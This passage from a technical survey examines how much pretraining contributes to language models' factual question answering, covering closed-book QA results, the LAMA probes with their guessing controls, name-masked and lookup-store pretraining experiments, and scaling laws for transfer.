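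Part of the gain from pretraining comes from a better ability to learn question-answer pairs and recognise them when reworded, rather than from stored facts about the world. BART-large gained 23 points on Natural Questions in CCQA, but by Lewis and colleagues' figures only about 4 of BART's points come from new questions. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning and recognising the training pairs. At least 10 of T5-11B's points come from new questions, which is much stronger evidence that it draws on facts from pretraining.

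### Questions built from SQuAD

A test that repeats few training questions shows more clearly what pretraining supplied, so Wang and colleagues used SQuAD questions without their passages. Only 1.0% of the test questions repeat a training question, and 24.0% have an answer that appears in the training set. BART-large scored 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 30.0% on WebQuestions, 24.9% on TriviaQA and 23.0% on Natural Questions.

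The lack of overlap accounts for most of this drop. If BART did as well on each kind of question in SQuAD as it did in Natural Questions, it would score 0.01 × 67.6 + 0.23 × 10.2 + 0.76 × 0.8, or about 3.6%. The rest may come from the way people wrote the SQuAD questions. They had a passage in front of them, so they often asked for details that few people would look up or put in a quiz.

A score of 1.5% could mean that BART never stored the facts, or that it stored them but could not use them to answer questions. To try to distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues trained BART further on the SQuAD passages, which contain the facts, hiding 30% of the tokens at random. They then repeated their test of restoring missing answers, which they call reciting. They also fine-tuned BART on some questions about the passages and tested it on others.

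With all 20,279 passages, the extra training hardly helped. The reciting score rose by half a point, to 2.7%, and the question-answering score by 0.3 points, to 1.8%. BART learned smaller collections, but its reciting score fell as they grew, to 34.3% with 1,094 passages and 3.9% with 6,020. The table shows the three smallest collections. Human judges marked the answers to the questions because exact match rejected some correct ones.

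| Passages | Reciting, before extra training | Reciting, after | Questions, without extra training | Questions, after | Number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 10 |
| 160 | 5.2% | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 93 |
| 547 | 3.6% | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 306 |

With 547 passages, BART could restore two-thirds of the missing answers but answered only 7% of the questions. The extra training added two correct answers out of 93 on the middle collection and six out of 306 on the largest. The 30% on the smallest collection is three questions out of ten.

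Part of the difficulty was recalling the right information. After training on a passage saying that Southern California is often abbreviated "SoCal", BART was asked for the abbreviation and answered "Southern California". Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned BART to write out the relevant passage before answering, which raised its score from 6.5% to 20.4% with 160 passages and from 6.9% to 11.8% with 547.

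Fine-tuning on questions also made BART worse at reciting the passages it had learned. Its reciting score fell from 72.6% to 10.9% with 160 passages, and from 66.3% to 2.4% with 547. The fine-tuning may have erased the passages from its weights, or BART may have kept them but started responding to every input as if it were a question. When Wang and colleagues put different markers around passages and questions in training, the score after fine-tuning was 51.4% with 160 passages and 16.2% with 547, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

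The reciting test is easier than the question test in one respect, because BART sees the rest of a passage it has trained on. It may restore a phrase from memory of that exact text without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Even so, the results show that a fine-tuned model can fail on a question even when its weights contain the sentence that answers it, so BART's 0.8% on new questions with new answers is not a safe measure of how much it learned in pretraining.

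Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model that had been further trained on SQuAD passages alone correctly answered 33.5% of questions about them without seeing the passages, barely more than before that training. It answered 47.0% when it also trained on statements it had generated from the passages, after reinforcement learning had improved how it wrote them. *SPA* (2026) extends this approach to as many as 3,200 synthetic texts for each of 200 SQuAD passages.

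## What can be guessed without knowing the fact

A model can answer correctly by guessing, for instance from the sound of a person's name. Such guesses rarely help on open questions like those in TriviaQA, but they often succeed on factual probes, in which a model fills in a blank in a statement.

### The LAMA probe

Many later probes build on LAMA, the test by Petroni and colleagues. Its largest part contains 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as place of birth and native language. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation, such as "S was born in O", then filled in the subject S and left the object O blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and its answer counted as correct only if the right word came first. They used only facts whose object is a single token, because with longer answers they would also have had to decide how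 the model should generate them.

Without fine-tuning, Google's masked-prediction model BERT scored 31.1% in its base version (110 million parameters) and 32.3% in its large version (340 million).

Petroni and colleagues argued that such a score is a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, since a different template might bring out facts that theirs missed. For example, their template "S is O citizen" calls for a word like "Norwegian", but the reference answer is "Norway", and BERT-base scored 0.0% on that relation.

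However, the argument works only if correct answers come from stored facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score. On the two relations about capitals, where answers rarely repeat, BERT-base scored 68.0% and this strategy scored 1.8%. On the other 39 relations, BERT-base led by an average of only about six points.

### Prompts that learn the answers

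Other researchers tried to raise the lower bound by finding better prompts (the text around the blank). They collected Wikidata facts that were not in LAMA and looked for prompts that worked well on them. One method, LPAQA, mines and paraphrases ordinary sentences. Another, AutoPrompt, searches for any string of words that raises the score, and often produces nonsense. Both methods rely on the assumption that facts about other people and places cannot help with the test, because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help you guess John Donne's.

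Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this assumption is wrong. They began by building a stronger method of the same kind, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the prompt with adjustable vectors. In its simplest form, the model receives

subject, v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, blank.

For BERT-base, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, like the model's own word vectors, but it does not have to match any real word. OptiPrompt trains separate vectors for each relation r and leaves BERT's weights unchanged. It minimises the loss

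L_r = −(1/|D_r|) Σ log P(blank = o | t_r(s)),

where the sum runs over the training pairs (s, o) in D_r, and t_r(s) is the prompt with subject s filled in. A right answer to which BERT gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. There were 800 training pairs for each relation.

OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 48.6%. To find out whether BERT had stored the extra facts or OptiPrompt's vectors had learned them from the training pairs, Zhong and colleagues first tried two simple programs that use only those pairs. One, the class prior, always gives the relation's most common answer in the training pairs, and it scored 17.3%. Always giving the most common answer in the test would score 22.0%, but the two answers are not always the same.

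The other program, a naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It picks the object o with the highest value of

P(o | r) × ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | o),

where the wᵢ are the tokens of the name. It estimates each factor by counting:

P(w | o) = (count(o, w) + 1) / Σᵥ (count(o, v) + 1).

Here count(o, w) is how often w appears in the names of subjects whose answer is o, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding 1 keeps a single unfamiliar word from ruling out an answer.

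Naive Bayes scored 24.6%. It scored 59.6% on the "member of" relation, compared with 2.2% for the class prior, apparently because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, compared with 8.9% for the class prior, by learning, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

### Controls with random weights

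The training pairs therefore contain useful patterns, but prompts might not be able to exploit them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training OptiPrompt on a BERT-base network with entirely random weights. In another control they randomised only the word vectors and kept the pretrained layers above them. They also fine-tuned both of these networks directly on the training pairs, since fine-tuning can learn patterns that a few prompt vectors cannot. Averaging their published results over the 41 relations gives these scores:

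| Network | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| Only word vectors random | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| Pretrained | 48.6% | 51.9% (on a smaller test set) |

On a model with entirely random weights, OptiPrompt got nearly all its right answers by learning the most common answer. Fine-tuning did better than this on some relations. It scored 70.2% on manufacturers, where always giving the most common answer would score less than 9%.

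Keeping the pretrained layers helped most where the question contains the answer. OptiPrompt's score rose from 9.6% to 42.8% on "applies to jurisdiction" facts, such as that the Governor of Tasmania is a legal term in Tasmania. The pretrained layers can probably still copy a word from one position to another, even without information about what it means.

Comparing fine-tuned models with and without pretraining also shows how much pretraining adds on this test. On the smaller test set, BERT-base scored 19.8% when randomly initialised and 51.9% when pretrained, so the gain is 32.1 points, or 62% of the pretrained score. BERT-large, RoBERTa and ALBERT gained between 31 and 35 points. The gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were similar in points but made up nearly all of the pretrained score.

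These controls may underestimate guessing, because a prompt can exploit the training pairs better on a pretrained network. AutoPrompt scored 0% with entirely random weights, but on pretrained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for "position held" made BERT answer "bishop" to every question, which was right 27% of the time. Adding one word can also push BERT toward a single answer. When LPAQA added "a" to the end of "S has the position of", the share of questions BERT answered with "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%.

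### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA in two. They called a fact easy if naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned control networks got it right, and hard if none of them did. These are BERT-base's scores, with each relation counting equally:

| Prompts | 23,493 hard facts | 10,546 easy facts | All 34,039 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual templates | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
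| LPAQA | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's improvement over the manual templates comes almost entirely from the easy facts. OptiPrompt also gained 34 points on those, but its 8.7-point gain on the hard facts is better evidence of stored knowledge. Multiplying its score on each relation by that relation's number of hard facts gives about 7,200 right answers, or 21% of the whole test, compared with about 5,200 for the manual templates. Some of the extra 2,000 must come from better wording, since nearly 300 are about citizenship, where the manual template scored zero.

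Individual answers show both recall and guessing. When prompted for the city where Francis Hagerup worked, the model answered "London" with the manual template, "Copenhagen" with AutoPrompt, and "Oslo", the correct answer, with OptiPrompt. But with OptiPrompt it also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, the most common answer for continents.

Zhong and colleagues warn that a hard fact may still be guessable. "Apple Store Online is owned by Apple" counts as hard because all three controls missed it, although the answer is in the name. BERT may also have stored some easy facts. With all four kinds of prompt, it correctly named Porsche as the maker of the Porsche Cayenne. Naive Bayes answered "Honda", but at least one of the fine-tuned control networks got it right, so the fact counts as easy. BERT may have learned it from text or just copied the first word, and its answer would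 look the same either way. So the 21% is only an estimate of what BERT-base has stored, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Names and skewed answers

A model can guess from names without any extra training pairs, because it can learn in pretraining which names are common in which countries. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that BERT gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

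To measure the effect, they removed questions with revealing names from LAMA, creating a set known as LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, which removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The starting score is below 31.1% because they included some further questions about births and deaths.

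The filters also delete facts that BERT may really know, so part of the drop could come from losing well-known facts. But when Poerner and colleagues replaced the names with vectors from another system trained on Wikipedia, the filters lowered BERT's score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the remaining questions are not much harder, and that BERT had relied on the names.

In LAMA-UHN, some answers are still much more common than others. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on it, more than BERT-base's 21.8% with the manual templates. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced WIKI-UNI, a version of LAMA in which every answer to a relation is equally common. BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA but only 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions on WIKI-UNI were almost as concentrated on a few words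 as they were on LAMA. The five words it predicted most often for a relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers cover less than 8% of the questions in WIKI-UNI.

Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, giving BERT prompts such as "... was born in ...". In more than half of the relations, its predictions from these prompts had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions on WIKI-UNI. A prompt with the wrong meaning can also score better than one with the right meaning. For the place where someone worked, "S was born in O" scored 40.25% on LAMA, while "S used to work in O" scored 11.01%.

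They concluded that LAMA scores mainly reflect how well the answers a prompt favours match those in the test. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since BERT-large's 16.47% on WIKI-UNI is about ten times the score from always giving the same answer. The even spread of answers also brings in more rare ones, which BERT may have learned less well. A prompt's bias can also hide knowledge the model has, as well as make it appear to have knowledge it lacks. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes a question that the model answered correctly only after a correction for the prompt's bias.

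### Why random weights score well here

Networks with random initial weights scored about 20% on LAMA after fine-tuning but under 1% on closed-book questions. One reason is that each LAMA answer is a single token, so the network never has to generate a longer name. LAMA's questions also use one template per relation, so the network needs to understand little English.

An uneven distribution of answers probably helps guessing the most. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the continent questions, because Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands, and French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages. A network with random weights scored 72.3% on the continent questions by learning to answer "Antarctica". In TriviaQA, which mixes questions of every kind, no single answer is right for more than a tiny share of the questions.

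The two relations about capitals support this explanation. Like the rest of LAMA, they use short answers and fixed templates, but their answers hardly ever repeat. The fully random network scored 0.0% on them, both with OptiPrompt and after fine-tuning.

### Newer probes

More recent probes mostly try to prevent guessing through their choice of questions and answers. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives a model complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. It excludes names that reveal the answer and makes each answer to a relation equally common. Random choice scores 4.7% on its 7,731 facts, while BERT-base scored 18.4% and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023) scored 66.9%.

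Even when the answers are balanced, a model can guess from partial knowledge. Most relations in BEAR have about 23 possible answers, and a model that narrowed them down to five and guessed among those would score 20%, slightly more than BERT-base. Reaching Llama 2's score this way would be much harder.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) made this kind of narrowing harder by choosing similar wrong answers, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. They trained a model first on English and then on Persian text with certain facts removed, to test whether it could still give those facts in Persian. It scored substantially higher when the wrong answers were chosen at random, because a Persian name was often enough to pick out the one Iranian city.

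Another approach is to look for signs of guessing in the model's behaviour. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same statement. The researchers found thousands of confident answers about invented people, even though a model cannot have stored anything about them. They also reviewed 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had therefore assumed it knew. They judged that 510 of these completions (42%) probably relied on cues such as the sound of a name. As with LAMA's easy facts, the model may still have stored some of those 510 facts.

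Guessing is less of a problem in benchmarks with free-form answers, though *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) still leaves out yes/no questions because models can guess the answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) control for guessing by comparing the start of a right answer with the start of a wrong answer of the same type that is equally likely beforehand.

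## Separating stored facts from language skill

The gain from pretraining reflects both stored facts and language skill. To separate them, researchers need a network that has learned English but few facts. Some have tried to build one by hiding facts during pretraining, and others by keeping the text the same and changing which words the network has to predict.

### Pretraining without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training text contained names. For one network in each pair, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products and events with placeholders, but left dates and numbers unchanged. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE marks a country, city or state. A name kept the same placeholder throughout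 a document but usually had a different one in other documents. The network could therefore follow who did what within a text without learning anything lasting about Obama.

Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on the training questions for each test, then tested them with and without a passage containing the answer. These are the results for SmolLM-1.7B, a network with 1.7 billion parameters, after pretraining on 2.5 billion tokens:

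| Test | Ordinary text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 34.7% | 3.9% |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| LAMA, passage supplied | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Four other networks, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Training on placeholders does not seem to have reduced language skill. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a network with about a billion parameters averaged 65.8 after training on placeholders and 64.4 after training on ordinary text. At face value, about nine-tenths of the closed-book score depends on facts attached to names.

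### Whether the closed-book test was fair

But Cohen and colleagues describe hiding the names in test questions too, and they mention no exception in their section on closed-book questions. "Where was Dante born?" would become "Where was PERSON17 born?", which no network could answer, however many facts it had stored. The network would also tend to answer with a placeholder, and a program can turn a placeholder back into a name only if that name was in the input. The test design would therefore cause part of the collapse.

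One published figure seems to rule this out, but it may only repeat another result. The network trained on placeholders averages 2.9% on closed-book LAMA and SQuAD, and the table lists the same 2.9% for a version of the test with the names left in. However, the accompanying discussion describes that version only in tests with supporting text.

Another result suggests otherwise. Cohen and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on text with placeholders. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, which would be impossible if placeholders had replaced the names in its questions. Either only this network received ordinary questions, so its score is not comparable with the 2.9%, or all the closed-book questions kept their names and the collapse to 2.9% is real. The published description does not make clear which.

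Replacing only some of the names also doesn't show whether the networks stored fewer facts. The closed-book score was 20.9% when the program replaced half of the names it found in the training text, and 9.0% when it replaced three-quarters. If the networks had lost no knowledge but the program had hidden the same share of names in the questions, they would have scored roughly a half and a quarter of 34.1%, or 17% and 9%. Networks that had stored fewer facts could produce the same pattern.

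In a test that did not depend on the questions, Cohen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify an entity from a network's internal vectors. The classifiers were right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary network and 52.1% for the one trained on placeholders. This suggests a real loss of knowledge, though a vector can identify an entity without containing any facts about it.

Replacing names with placeholders also leaves some facts in the training text. The program missed 10 to 13% of names, most of them probably rare, and a sentence can still identify a person by description. So even a fair closed-book test would not show exactly what a network without facts can do.

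The ordinary network's 33.4% on SQuAD is also surprisingly high. Wang and colleagues measured 1.5% for BART-large, and only 1.8% after extra training on the passages that contain the answers. More lenient marking might explain some of the difference, but if the 33.4% is uncertain, the size of the drop from it is uncertain too.

Cohen and colleagues think the network scored higher with a passage because it learned to rely more on the text it was given. Placeholders may also make answers easier to find, because each one shows whether it stands for a person or a place. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, the network trained on placeholders scored 93.8 when the test used placeholders and 89.6 when it used ordinary text.

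The ordinary network's closed-book LAMA score also fell, from 34.7% to 27.3%, when Cohen and colleagues increased the training text from 2.5 to 10 billion tokens. The smaller collection was almost 90% Wikipedia, which covers the facts in LAMA and contains the SQuAD passages, while the larger one was a general mixture with much more web text. The drop was therefore probably caused by the change in the type of text rather than the increase in its amount.

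### Keeping facts in a separate store

Another way to keep facts out of the weights is to let the network look them up during training, then turn the lookup off for the test. This avoids the main problem with placeholders because names can stay in the questions.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark facts in Wikipedia and copy them into a database. In the training text, a lookup for Napoleon's birth date returns "August 15, 1769" just before the sentence gives the same date. The training loss leaves out the returned value:

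L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside the returned values.

Training therefore does not reward the network for predicting the first copy of the date, and the network can produce the second by copying the first. As a result, training does little to make the network memorise the date.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained four networks this way and tested them on 11,615 LAMA statements. With the database turned off, the largest network (382 million parameters) completed 38.5% correctly, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary network trained on the same articles. The three smaller networks scored 8.5 to 11.4 points below their ordinary counterparts. On five multiple-choice tests of language and common sense, the largest network averaged 37.8%, against 37.7% for the ordinary one. Random choice would score 30.7%, so these tests could easily miss a difference in language skill.

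In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more text and a more flexible store. Their network searches the store with one of its internal vectors instead of writing out a query. They trained a version with 360 million parameters on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, with some Wikipedia at the end, and compared it with an ordinary network trained on the same text. Neither network was fine-tuned on questions.

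| Test | Ordinary network | Lookup network, store off | Lookup network, store on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| LAMA statements | 50.5% | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| PopQA, rare entities | 18.9% | 17.3% | 50.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3% | 0.5% | 21.7% |

Without its store, the lookup network scored half as high as the ordinary network on TriviaQA and a third lower on LAMA. The gap on PopQA is small enough to be noise. On the same five multiple-choice tests that Zhao and colleagues used, the two networks averaged 55.1% and 55.0%, this time well above random guessing. Two networks with similar language skill can therefore differ by a factor of two on closed-book questions, which is good evidence that stored facts contribute to closed-book scores separately from language skill.

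The 9.2% on TriviaQA still can't be attributed to language skill alone. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the marking program found 97% of the facts, but when a fact appears thousands of times, the program will miss some of those appearances. Guessing also raises scores, especially on LAMA.

With the store turned off, the network may also fail to state some facts held in its parameters, because it has learned to look facts up before stating them. The loss was also uneven. When the networks wrote short biographies, 16.2% of the lookup network's claims were correct without the store, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary network.

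### Changing which words the network predicts

Salient span masking keeps the facts in the text and trains the network to recall them by hiding one name or date at a time. Roberts and colleagues found that after 100,000 updates of this extra pretraining, the 11-billion-parameter T5's score rose from 42.3% to 51.0% on TriviaQA, by 3.6 points on WebQuestions, and by about two points on Natural Questions.

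Hiding random spans in the same sentences brought no significant improvement, so additional training on those sentences does not explain the gain. Random spans often cover words such as "was", which a network can restore from grammar alone, while restoring a name or date more often requires factual knowledge.

Salient span masking may have made existing facts easier to recall rather than storing more of them, since producing a missing name is much like answering a question. This would fit another result: when Roberts and colleagues continued T5's pretraining on whole Wikipedia articles with ordinary masking, its scores hardly changed. They suggest that T5 had already seen plenty of Wikipedia in its original web text. If so, salient span masking mostly gave it new practice on facts it had already read.

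Smaller models gain much less. In *Studying Strategically*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) gave BART-base (140 million parameters) the same amount of extra training on Wikipedia with different words hidden. Its TriviaQA score rose from 21.8% to 22.9% with random masking, to 23.6% with salient span masking, and to 24.7% when a small network trained on TriviaQA answers chose to hide phrases that a quiz might ask about. They think BART gained less than T5 because it is smaller.

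*Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether masking affects reading. It compared several kinds of masking on the same collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. One kind hid a name only if Wikidata listed it as the sole correct answer. For example, in a sentence saying that Steven Spielberg directed *War Horse*, it could hide Spielberg's name but not the film's title, since he directed several films. The table gives scores for RoBERTa-base on LAMA, on the version of LAMA with balanced answers (WIKI-UNI), and on six sets of questions with the passage supplied.

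| Words hidden in extra pretraining | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Passage supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | 19.9% | 10.5% | 69.5% |
| Random tokens | 25.0% | 14.2% | 69.2% |
| Names | 29.1% | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Names with only one correct answer | 33.0% | 16.3% | 69.6% |

The choice of which words to hide greatly affected scores on LAMA but had almost no effect on questions that came with a passage, so it did not make the network a better reader. But hiding names beat hiding random tokens by 4.1 points on LAMA and only 0.8 on WIKI-UNI, so much of the advantage on LAMA may have come from learning which answers are common. On another probe, hiding names raised accuracy almost as much for facts missing from the extra text as for facts in it, which also suggests that the network got better at recalling or guessing answers.

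### Pretraining on Wikipedia alone

Every answer in Natural Questions appears in Wikipedia, so Roberts and colleagues tried pretraining T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone. They trained it on up to a trillion tokens, as many as the original T5, but it did much worse than the original at every stage. Pretraining on text that contains the answers is evidently not enough. They suspect that Wikipedia is too small and that the network overfitted, meaning it memorised the wording of its training text instead of learning patterns that work elsewhere. If Wikipedia has about 3 billion tokens, a trillion tokens is more than 300 passes through it.

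For comparison, Feldman and colleagues trained one ordinary 360-million-parameter network on Wikipedia alone and another mostly on web pages. The Wikipedia network completed 46.3% of the LAMA statements, not far below the web network's 50.5%, but it answered only 7.5% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 18.6%. It also averaged 41.8% on the five multiple-choice tests, against 55.0%. The Wikipedia network may have stored many of the facts but lacked the broader language skill needed to use them in answering quiz questions. However, the web pages also contain other facts, and the network trained on them had 70% more updates, which could explain some of the gap.

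### A much higher score from random weights

Ye and colleagues also report, in passing, a result that conflicts with CCQA. A BART-base network fine-tuned from random weights on Natural Questions scored about 20% on the development questions. The pretrained version scored 24.7%, so pretraining added only 4 to 5 points. In CCQA, the larger BART scored 0.75% from random weights and gained 23 points from pretraining.

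The 20% is plausible because the program that matches questions by their rare words scored 22.2% without any pretraining, though on the test questions rather than the development ones. A network that memorised the training pairs and recognised close copies should score close to that. The remaining gain is also close to the 4 points BART earned on new questions in the study by Lewis and colleagues. If Ye and colleagues' figure is right, the networks in CCQA were badly undertrained, and most of BART's gain on Natural Questions would disappear with better training.

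Ye and colleagues give no such figure for TriviaQA, but the gain there could also shrink, since the better of the two lookup programs scored 28.9%, more than BART-large. T5's 51.0% is much harder to explain this way, because it is 22 points above what that program scored by copying training answers.

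## The gain measured as extra training data

Another way to measure the gain from pretraining is by how much more task data a randomly initialised network would need to match a pretrained one. On some tasks it needs none, because the task's training set is already large enough. For factual questions, whether the extra examples contain the answers matters more than how many there are.

### Other tasks with and without pretraining

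Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison across several tasks in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5. They pretrained a network with 220 million parameters on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on each task for 262,144 updates. They also trained the same architecture on each task from random weights for the same number of updates. The scores are now out of date, but they show how much the gain from pretraining varies between tasks.

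| Task | Random start | Pretrained | Gain | Share of pretrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 50.31 | 80.88 | 30.57 | 38% |
| SuperGLUE | 53.04 | 71.36 | 18.32 | 26% |
| GLUE | 66.22 | 83.28 | 17.06 | 20% |
| English to Romanian | 24.04 | 27.65 | 3.61 | 13% |
| News summaries | 17.60 | 19.24 | 1.64 | 9% |
| English to German | 25.86 | 26.98 | 1.12 | 4% |
| English to French | 39.77 | 39.82 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

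GLUE, like SuperGLUE, is a collection of language-understanding tests. The summary and translation scores are based on how many short runs of words the output has in common with a reference text. The shares are not strictly comparable, because guessing scores higher on some tests than on others. In one SuperGLUE task, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The random start scored 54% on it, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the pretrained network scored 68%.

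A randomly initialised network answered half the questions in SQuAD, which supplies the passage containing the answer, but the same kind of network scored under 1% on closed-book questions in CCQA. Task data alone can evidently teach a network enough English to find many answers in a text. Part of the difference may come from training time, since Raffel and colleagues allowed 13 times as many updates as Huber and colleagues.

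In translation, the gain shrinks as the training set grows. Romanian has the smallest of the three training sets and the largest gain. French has tens of millions of sentence pairs, and Raffel and colleagues included it to see what happens when task data are plentiful. Its gain of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09 between repeated runs of the pretrained network, so the true gain may be zero. As Raffel and colleagues explain, this is probably because, with so many examples, a randomly initialized network can learn from the task itself whatever pretraining would have supplied. The lack of French in the pretraining text doesn't explain the small gain, because the text was all in English and so had no German or Romanian either.

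### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much task data pretraining saves, which Raffel and colleagues had not done. The task was to predict Python code, and they trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of it, some from random weights and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They measured each network's loss on held-out Python, which is lower when the network gives the correct next token a higher probability.

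Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. The researchers look along the curve for randomly initialised networks of the same size to find how many characters, D_E, produce the same loss. The difference is the effective data transferred:

D_T = D_E − D_F.

When Python was scarce, a power law fitted the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those for the vocabulary and word positions. For pretraining on text, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

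Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. Then D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining on text is therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the network received. Hernandez and colleagues got about 1,000 times for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

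With ten times as much Python data, D_T rises only by a factor of 1.5, so the multiple falls from 475 to about 72. With a network ten times larger, D_T rises by a factor of 2.4. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, so pretraining helped more at first but its advantage faded faster as Python data was added.

Some Python might have slipped into the ordinary text and inflated these figures. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python, so Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python on purpose. If hidden Python had explained the earlier result, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, so most of the benefit had come from the ordinary text.

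Recent comparisons in other fields also find large gains from pretraining. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tests a model that predicts energies and forces in materials. After pretraining on less accurate calculations, the model did better with 1,000 accurate data points than one trained from random weights did with more than 10,000. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), speech recognisers trained from random weights on 82 hours of recordings scored 60 to 77 points worse than pretrained ones, though the learning rate was untuned.

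The effect of model size is less consistent. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same kind of power law to heart recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, but the relative reduction was larger for smaller models, the opposite of the result for Python.

### When pretraining stops helping

The Python formula holds only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as having at most a tenth of the Python a network would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Pretraining made small networks worse when they had close to the full amount or more. Networks with a million parameters did better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some pretrained networks never caught up with those trained from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times the full amount.

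Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights seem to adapt poorly to new data. However, they did little tuning, and larger networks might behave differently.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this effect in more than 450 training runs. They pretrained models on D₁ tokens, trained them further on D₂ tokens, and fitted the loss with

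L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

As D₁ grows, the model starts the second stage with a lower loss, but the exponent on D₂ moves closer to zero, so each further token lowers the loss less. In one experiment, a pretrained model was enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by copying its layers. At first it did better than a randomly initialised model of the same size, but with enough training the randomly initialised model overtook it. This comparison covered only enlarged models, not models that moved on to a new kind of text.

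Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a similar crossover with multilingual pretraining. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a model pretrained on many languages. The models that started from random weights overtook the pretrained ones after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Closed-book training sets are far too small to reach that point.

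### The transfer gap between two kinds of text

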